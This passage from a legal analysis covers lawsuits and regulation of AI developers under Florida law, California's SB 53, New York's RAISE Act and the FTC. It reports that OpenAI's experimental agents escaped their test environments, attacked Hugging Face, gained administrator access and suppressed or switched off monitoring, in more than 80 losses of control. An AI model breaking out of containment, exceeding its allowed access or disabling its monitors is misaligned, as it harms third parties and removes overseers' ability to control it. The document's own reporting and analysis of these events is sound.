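Florida and OpenAI spent much of the summer disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July because the count on children's data relies on a federal privacy law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida, which had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, called the move "preposterous" and asked on 10 July for the case to return to state court. In September the federal judge, Aileen Cannon, agreed that the court had no jurisdiction, according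 to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

The ruling returned the case to Highlands County, where Florida wants a jury trial, without deciding anything about OpenAI's statements. The October plaintiffs, who also sued in state courts, can cite it against similar attempts to move their cases, although it does not bind judges elsewhere.

As of early December, there are no public reports of a ruling on Florida's request for an injunction or of a motion by OpenAI to dismiss the state's suit. The October cases are at an earlier stage. Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the university gunman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes this investigation as separate from the civil suit. Prosecutors would have to prove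 a crime, which would take more than a misleading sentence on a parental-controls page.

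## Published safety frameworks under California's SB 53: disputes over OpenAI and Anthropic

Florida's complaint mentions OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only in passing, but a separate California law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it since January 2026. The state can seek penalties from a company that breaks its framework or misleads people about it. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and Anthropic removed the best-known promise from its framework.

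### What the law requires

The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Legislators acknowledged this in the act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) but found that some companies reported too little or reported inconsistently. The act requires a company to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models used inside the company. The company chooses its own thresholds and protections but must "implement" and "comply with" what it has written.

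The act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have to publish a framework. A model trained with fewer operations than the threshold is not a frontier model under the act, however capable it is, and outsiders usually can't check how much computing power a developer used. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

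When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can do this in a system card. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The act also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere belief without good grounds is not enough.

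The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. OpenAI's statements to parents about its alerts would therefore fall outside the act.

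A large developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue. The legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For a company just large enough to fall under the framework rules, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates the act but faces no penalty under it, although other laws still apply.

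### Who has to be misled

| | Ordinary deception law in California | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statement must mislead | Reasonable consumers | The act names no audience |
| Subject | Anything material to consumers | Catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework |
| Effect of an honest mistake | No defence | Excuses a reasonable statement, but not a breach of the framework |
| Maximum civil penalty | $2,500 per violation | $1 million per violation |

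SB 53 does not name an audience for the statements it covers, which matters most for technical documents. California could use the law to challenge a false statement about the security of model weights even if only researchers and officials had read it, whereas a consumer-law case would be hard to bring.

The state would still have to show that the statement was "materially" false or misleading, and the act doesn't define "materially." A developer might argue that the word has its usual meaning in consumer law, so the test would again be what customers care about. That test seems a poor fit for a law about catastrophes, since many of the victims would never have used the product. It would be more natural to ask whether the statement would matter to someone judging the risk, such as an official deciding whether to intervene.

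SB 53's larger maximum penalty may matter less than it appears to. If a court counted violations by the number of people misled, as the New Mexico court did with Meta, a company could owe more under ordinary consumer law once a statement had misled over 400 Californians. SB 53 would mainly make the case easier to prove. The state can also use both laws, because SB 53 adds to a company's other legal duties.

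New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026. According to the National Law Review, the version before the amendments banned only statements that a developer knew were false or misleading, and only in documents produced under the act. That version would not have covered a misleading interview. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law closely tracks California's in many respects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the ban on false or misleading statements applies to all frontier developers, large or small.

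New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, whereas California relies mainly on its attorney general. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million in either state. Enforcement in New York starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so New York could not enforce its law when the disputes over OpenAI and Anthropic began.

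### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning the model might help someone do serious damage by hacking. According to the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but activated the safeguards for it.

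According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's safety framework requires special protections for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case a model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said these protections did not appear to be in place when OpenAI released one such model.

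OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It had written in the system card that the extra protections were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and its internal experts agreed. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify this in the system card.

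Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure that the new one lacked the ability. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. It can truthfully say that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability in those tests, but this does not establish that the model lacks it.

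OpenAI's own description of GPT-5.3-Codex complicates the defence. In the system card's introduction, OpenAI promotes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks" that involve research and tool use, which many readers would call autonomy. The same passage describes a user steering the model while it works, so OpenAI could argue that finishing a long task under supervision is a different skill from autonomy.

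Under SB 53, whether OpenAI followed its framework is a separate question from whether it misled anyone. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI would have broken it by releasing the model without the safeguards. The court could penalise the company for that even if OpenAI sincerely believed it had complied, because the law's good-faith exception covers only statements. The same belief, if reasonable, could excuse what OpenAI wrote in the system card.

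A court would also have to decide how to treat ambiguity in a document the company wrote itself. Under ordinary deception law, a statement is deceptive if any reasonable reading of it is false. That approach would favour the Midas Project if its reading was reasonable. OpenAI could reply that a company should not be penalised for breaking an unclear rule, and courts are often cautious about laws that impose penalties. However, the legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes.

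If reasonable readers thought the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's clarification that they apply only to more autonomous models may be a material change. OpenAI would then have had to publish a revised framework and justify the revision, and a sentence in a system card might not be enough. It could have avoided much of this dispute by rewriting the framework before the release, as the Midas Project argued it should have.

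The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing California's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nine months later, California sued over OpenAI's statements about internal testing. No court appears to have ruled on the SB 53 allegation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

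### What Anthropic changed

According to Johnston's summary, a company may also change its plan, and Anthropic did so that same month. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict protections. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the required protections were not ready before the next level.

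Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that commitment. It also turns some of the company's future obligations into industry-wide recommendations, including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting model weights from well-resourced attackers. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, and regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models more fully than system cards do.

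Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. On this view, a careful company that stops while others continue loses influence over the technology and makes nobody safer. Anthropic (2026) also said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings in more than two years of using it.

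In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new approach, was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had talked of revising the policy as they learned more, but had never said it depended on other companies adopting something similar. The commenter argued that Anthropic could have stated such a condition in the policy.

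This seems to me the critics' best point; competition between AI developers was hardly a surprise in 2023. 

A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company that made it, and a reader could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic had allowed for rivals that would not pause.

Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI's reading of its framework, objected in October that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the objection and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both the second document and the revised policy as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic had made sacrifices for safety in the same year, including supporting SB 53 when AI regulation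 was politically unpopular.

Anthropic's use of two documents could limit what California can enforce. If the compliance framework is the one Anthropic publishes to satisfy SB 53, breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy might not violate the law's duty to comply. Anthropic would still be liable for a materially misleading statement about that policy, because the law's ban on such statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

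### When an open change is enough

Anthropic announced its new policy, and the press reported that the company had dropped its pause commitment. Someone who subscribed to its chatbot in March could hardly claim that the old policy had misled them, unless Anthropic was still repeating the promise elsewhere. SB 53 similarly lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification in time.

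Announcing a change helps people less if they have already acted on the old promise and can't undo their decision. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had collected customers' personal information under a promise not to share it without consent, then changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to the data it already had. The FTC alleged that this was unfair because customers could not take back information they had already given.

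Most of Anthropic's customers are in a better position, because a monthly subscriber who cared about the pause commitment could cancel after February with little loss. A business that had signed a long contract because of the commitment would have a stronger complaint, especially if Anthropic's sales staff had mentioned it. Employees who joined because of the policy, or officials who saw less need for regulation because of it, may have relied on it more heavily than any customer did, but consumer law generally doesn't protect them.

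Even a customer who relied on the promise would have to show that it was misleading when Anthropic made it. A company that intends to keep a promise, keeps it for two years and then openly withdraws it has not necessarily deceived anyone. The critics' case would be much stronger if internal messages showed that Anthropic never expected to pause, or if there were evidence that Anthropic continued when its policy required a pause. It also helps Anthropic that it was open about future revisions, though a reader who expected better thresholds might not have expected the company to drop the central commitment.

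SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing changes to a framework also leaves a gap. A developer could drop a safeguard from its framework on 1 March, release a model without it the next day and publish the new framework on 31 March. It would have met the deadline, but for most of the month the public would have been reading a promise that no longer applied. California could argue that leaving the old version online was itself a misleading statement, and a company that knew about the change would find it hard to plead good faith.

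### What METR could check

The Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in February give outsiders more to examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October.

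Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

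Anthropic's conclusion may be right even though its evidence is weak. The weak evidence could be a problem under the FTC's substantiation rule, but under SB 53, METR's agreement would help Anthropic show that its rating was reasonable. The criticism of its methods would matter more if Anthropic gave a more capable model the same rating without better evidence.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could assess the company's reasoning but not check the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The internal version included examples missing from the public report, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 lets companies redact documents they publish under the act to protect trade secrets or security, provided they describe and justify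 the redactions. Readers who know that something is missing still can't tell whether it would make the company look better or worse.

In November METR published two further assessments, for which Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The public saw less of the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and freely share its main conclusions.

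Some failures become public only because a company reports them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. If the company had said during those months that its filters covered every conversation, the statement would have been false. If it had said so after SB 53 took effect in January, whether the law excused the statement would depend on what Anthropic had done to check.

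Better access would not settle every question. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that filters were running on a given day, but can mostly offer only a second opinion on a claim that misalignment is unlikely.

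### Whether liability makes frameworks vaguer

A company that can be penalized for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. A reader responding to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on LessWrong, made a similar objection to the law's ban on misleading statements. The reader thought the ban would encourage companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all, especially when their views went against prevailing opinion.

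The two disputes give the objection some support. OpenAI faced the allegation partly because it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that it had to. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to wait for proof. Anthropic dropped its firmest commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it cited competition, a reason it would have had without the law. Amodei's defence of flexibility fits the objection better, though wanting room to change course is not the same as fearing a $1 million penalty.

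SB 53 makes it difficult for large developers to stay completely silent, because they must address all ten subjects and report on each new frontier model. It does much less to prevent vagueness. A company could probably promise "appropriate" protections for "sufficiently dangerous" models, and it would be hard to show that the company had broken that promise. The good-faith exception gives some protection to companies that write more precisely, but it covers only their statements. It doesn't cover a failure to keep a precise promise, which is where companies have the strongest incentive to be vague.

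The objection is weaker for reports about what a company has already done. A regulator can check a report of past conduct more easily than a conditional promise to pause, and Anthropic now publishes more about its present risks and safeguards while promising less about the future. Legislators could reduce the remaining incentive to write vaguely by setting a minimum level of detail, for example by requiring each framework to name the tests that trigger a safeguard and the date by which the safeguard must be working. The quality of those tests would still be limited by the science Cotra describes.

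## California's lawsuit over OpenAI's statements about internal testing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. In July, experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing had left their test environment and attacked the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

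Regulators challenged Evolv, Meta and Character.AI over claims about products that people were already using. Bonta's deception claim is about how OpenAI handled experimental models that its customers could not use, and the known victims were mostly other organisations. It is unsettled whether a consumer-protection law covers what a developer says about its own laboratory.

### The assurances California calls misleading

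The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI repeatedly reassured users and the public about how it developed its models. The table lists these assurances as the state describes them, with the answer OpenAI seems most likely to give.

| Alleged assurance | What California sets against it | OpenAI's likely answer |
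|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests models in environments strong enough to stop them breaking out | The July attack, more than 80 losses of control, and agents that gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems | It promised strong isolation, which is different from perfect isolation |
| It monitors models robustly and oversees experiments constantly | OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks, then learned of the attack from Hugging Face | Monitoring was in place, and a failure does not make it a sham |
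| It applies appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI removed protections from experimental models that it builds into released ones | Testers have to remove some protections to find out what a model can do |

The state paraphrases these assurances in the opening of its complaint, but a court will want OpenAI's exact words. "We test models in isolated environments" could be true even if a model escaped, whereas a single escape would disprove a claim that the environments were strong enough to prevent one. Likewise, a claim of "constant" oversight is much easier to disprove than a claim of "robust" monitoring.

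The monitoring claim has the clearest published source. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. A court can compare the company's conduct with that written policy. But OpenAI could reply, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex, that the framework required a particular protection only for models with certain abilities.

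The meaning of "oversight" may also be in dispute. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test. If OpenAI did the same, the word could mislead subscribers even if specialists would consider it accurate.

California also cites OpenAI's later disclosures. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) writes that the company reported in early October that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The October report is strong evidence against the description "robust", but the state would still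 have to show that the weakness existed when OpenAI gave its assurances, and that OpenAI either knew about it or had no good grounds for giving them. The November research is weaker evidence about any particular statement because it describes a general trend.

Developers commonly test a model's hacking ability with its safeguards removed, because if the model refuses every request to hack something, the test mostly measures its refusals. Outsiders' safety then depends mostly on the test environment. A reader who had learned only that OpenAI used "appropriate safeguards throughout development" would probably not guess this, so California has a reasonable argument that the assurance was a half-truth.

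### More than 80 losses of control

California says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A report excerpted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Bonta describing these as incidents "involving loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites". OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That leaves at least 53, or about two-thirds, undisclosed.

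The figure of 80 escapes is hard to interpret without the total number of tests. If OpenAI had run 100,000 experiments, it would have lost control in fewer than one in a thousand. A claim that escapes were rare might then be accurate, but a claim that the environments prevented escapes would still be false.

To judge the monitoring claim, it would be more useful to know how many of the 80 incidents OpenAI's own systems caught, and how quickly. The total would partly support the company if those systems had caught 75 within minutes, but it would be very damaging if OpenAI found most of the incidents only by searching old records after July. California alleges that OpenAI and outsiders have identified similar attacks since July, which suggests that at least some came to light late.

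The timing of OpenAI's statements also matters. An assurance published before any of the incidents might have been reasonable at the time, but leaving it online afterwards would be harder to defend. The state's best evidence would be an internal report of an escape followed by a new public statement that the test environments were secure.

The gap between 27 and 80 could support a separate deception claim if OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list. If it presented them as examples, the state would have to show that readers thought the list was complete. California also alleges that OpenAI stonewalled its investigators by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. That allegation is different from a deception claim because failing to comply with a subpoena can get a company into trouble with a court but does not deceive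 consumers.

### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, which is similar to the FTC's test for deception. A harmful practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing about it, so California could lose on deception and still win over how OpenAI ran its tests.

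Bonta's public remarks were mostly about conduct. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes his advice to makers of cars, toys and AI: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." A company could break that rule even if it had published nothing about safety.

The front of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. News reports of the suit also mention only those two grounds. The state could still invoke SB 53 under the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law by arguing that OpenAI failed to follow its published framework.

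Relying on the older law spares California SB 53's good-faith exception and its narrow subject matter, but limits the penalty to $2,500 per violation.

The state seeks that penalty from each of the two defendants, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted a violation by each defendant for every Californian customer who had seen a misleading assurance, and there were 100,000 such customers, the total would be $500 million.

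California courts have imposed penalties on that scale before. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The number of violations was based on the marketing materials the company had circulated. So although Bonta talks mainly about dangerous experiments, the deception claim probably accounts for most of the penalties OpenAI could face.

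California also wants OpenAI to return any money or property it obtained improperly (restitution) and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Restitution raises the difficult question of how much less a ChatGPT subscription would have been worth to a customer who knew about the test environments.

### Public nuisance

The nuisance claim suits the victims better. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the community shares, such as the use of a road or a river. California can prove one without identifying a misleading statement or a customer. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

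OpenAI could answer that the damage so far was to particular organisations, which can sue for themselves, and that no court has recognised a public right to an internet free of intruders. The state's reply rests on its fear, reported by Barmann, that agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals, emergency services and banks. A court can act against a nuisance before the most serious harm occurs, but it will want to know how likely that harm is. Either side can cite the 80 incidents, which caused limited known damage, on that question.

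The usual remedy for a nuisance is an order to end it, so the current state of OpenAI's laboratory matters more to the nuisance claim than to the deception claim. If the company's new safeguards work, there may be little left to stop. The October report about disabled monitoring is important because it came after OpenAI had announced improvements.

In New Mexico, Meta's poor disclosures helped prove a nuisance because they left parents unable to protect their children. The equivalent argument against OpenAI is weaker for the July attack, since Hugging Face already had to defend itself against human hackers and would hardly have relaxed its defences because of an assurance from OpenAI. The argument is stronger for the incidents that OpenAI has not made public, because an organisation that doesn't know an agent has been in its systems can't look for the damage. Some of the redacted messages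 OpenAI gave the state may have been warnings to such organisations, which would weaken the argument.

### Why a customer might care about an internal test

Materiality is the difficult part of the deception claim because an escape in the laboratory does not change how ChatGPT works for its users. The people harmed by an escape are third parties who did not choose OpenAI because of anything it wrote.

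One reason internal testing may matter to customers is that it could put their own information at risk. California alleges that experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. A law firm deciding whether to upload its clients' documents would want to know that. OpenAI has said that the July incident did not affect customer data, its products or its service. This is good evidence that customers were not harmed, but materiality depends on whether the information would affect their choices, and a firm may sensibly avoid a supplier whose systems were breached even if its own files were unaffected.

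A business might also treat the experiments as a guide to the product, and hesitate to use OpenAI's agents in its accounts department if OpenAI cannot control them in a laboratory. But California itself says that OpenAI builds safeguards into its released models and leaves them out of experimental ones, which weakens this argument because the business would be buying a model with safeguards.

Some customers also don't want to pay a company that endangers other people, and that preference has long mattered in California law. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Mistreatment of the workers would not have changed the shoes, and the statements appeared in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities as well as in places where shoppers might look. The state's supreme court nevertheless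 held that the Unfair Competition Law could apply to the statements, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to promote its sales.

The same court went further in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. It held that buyers who had relied on the label could sue even though the locks worked, and compared them with people who care whether food is kosher or a diamond comes from a war zone. On this reasoning, the claim "we contain our experiments" could matter to customers as "we treat our workers well" does.

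These precedents help California considerably, but they don't decide the case. Nike settled in 2003, before any court decided whether its statements were false. The buyers in *Kwikset* said they had chosen the locks because of the label on the package. Few ChatGPT users are likely to have read about OpenAI's test environments before subscribing, so finding some who had would strengthen the state's case.

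The Nike decision may also help OpenAI defend some of its statements. The court distinguished factual claims about a company's business from contributions to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly. California notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings look like public debate, and punishing OpenAI for them would be perverse in any case. Its statements about how it monitors its own models are much closer to Nike's claims about its factories, although OpenAI might argue that a framework written for researchers and officials was not promotional.

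A company's failure to disclose something is harder to challenge in court than a false assurance. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), a federal appeals court rejected a claim under California law that a chocolate maker should have disclosed child labour in its supply chain on its packaging. The labour did not affect how the chocolate functioned as a product, and the packaging contained no claim about it. State courts need not follow that decision, but it suggests that California should focus on what OpenAI told people about its tests and use the undisclosed incidents to show that those statements were incomplete.

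California should be able to get better evidence of materiality. Large customers often send suppliers security questionnaires, and those sent to OpenAI, along with its answers, would show what buyers asked and what the company told them. If its sales staff used the safety framework to win contracts, OpenAI could hardly call the framework irrelevant to customers. The state could also look at cancellations after 21 July, when OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". A lack of cancellations would help OpenAI only somewhat, for the same reason that schools staying with Evolv proved little.

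The claim therefore seems fairly strong for businesses that give OpenAI confidential data, but weak for casual users of a free chatbot. An order limited to what OpenAI tells business customers about security would be easier to justify than a penalty on OpenAI for each Californian who has opened ChatGPT.

### The 2025 agreement with Bonta

Bonta had negotiated with OpenAI about safety long before the July attack. As attorney general he supervises charities, so OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, had to deal with his office when it reorganised in 2025. That October, after a year-and-a-half investigation, he announced in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI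 over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes the agreement as binding and says it required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

A binding agreement with the state should be easier to enforce than an assurance to the public, because nobody has to prove what a reasonable consumer thought. Yet neither of the two grounds on the front of the complaint is a breach of that agreement. The agreement's terms may partly explain this. If the committee reviews a model only before release, it could have no say over an experiment that goes wrong months before the review.

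The agreement could still serve as evidence, because it shows that OpenAI knew the state cared about its safety practices. The company would therefore struggle to claim it didn't know such statements mattered to anyone. OpenAI could answer that Bonta examined its arrangements at length and accepted them. But he accepted promises about the future, and his approval in October 2025 doesn't show whether OpenAI was watching its agents the following July.

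Bonta has his own reasons to act firmly. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urged him in May 2026 to revisit the deal, arguing that it had failed to protect OpenAI's charitable mission. Some Californians may also have trusted OpenAI more because Bonta said safety would come first. Deception law gives them no claim for that because the assurance came from him rather than from OpenAI.

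### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI published its own account on 26 August. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and had compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said it was further isolating its test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring.

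These changes address much of what California complains about, and a judge may consider them when deciding what to order. They also imply that isolation and monitoring could have been better in July. As with Character.AI's late safeguards, that doesn't prove the earlier assurances were false. OpenAI will say that a responsible company always improves its defences after an attack.

In September the company went further and paused training of its most capable models. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, a detail California includes in its complaint. Six days is enough to fix a specific fault but short for a review of how a company tests its models. Whether the announcement gave a false impression depends on what OpenAI said about the pause's length and purpose.

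OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it, including detailed technical reports, independent reports and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

The point about other laboratories would not excuse a false statement, because each company is responsible for its own statements. It is more relevant to materiality, because a customer who learned the truth might have found no safer developer to switch to. It could also matter to the nuisance claim, just as other companies' share of the blame mattered in New Mexico's case against Meta.

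Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups filed their own suit. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two others joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. The groups sue under the same law as California and seek only an injunction. Unlike Bonta, they must show that they lost money or property through the practice they challenge, as private plaintiffs have had to do since 2004.

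Pusateri took a risk by using the word "transparent." California says that OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents it admitted to and, according to Headwaters Wire, that it "failed to substantially comply" with a subpoena. OpenAI could reply that it published more about the July attack than companies usually do after a security failure, and that describing every incident in detail might help attackers. Those are fair points, but people who read the word "transparent" might not expect OpenAI to have left most of the incidents undisclosed.

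### Where the case stands

The case is at a very early stage in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served the subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued less than seven weeks later. In a newsletter on 22 November, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he accused OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags". By early December, neither a ruling nor a formal answer from OpenAI had become public.

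California sued quickly and, by its own account, without most of the documents it had requested. New Mexico's lawyers could show a jury what Meta's staff had written to one another, while California so far has OpenAI's published reports, its admission about the 80 incidents and its general assurances. The lawsuit gives the state another way to demand internal records, including any that show who noticed each escape, when they noticed it, and what OpenAI was telling customers that week.

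## The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC, like California, wants to know how OpenAI's practices compare with what the company tells the public. The agency has demanded information from OpenAI every year since 2023, and from Anthropic in 2024 and 2026. It has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

### The 2023 inquiry and the chatbot study

The FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched, while Lina Khan chaired the agency. The *Washington Post* published the 20-page document that July. The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, and whether ChatGPT had harmed people by making false statements about them. It asked about a bug that had exposed some users' payment information, and requested any research on how well consumers understood the accuracy of ChatGPT's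 answers.

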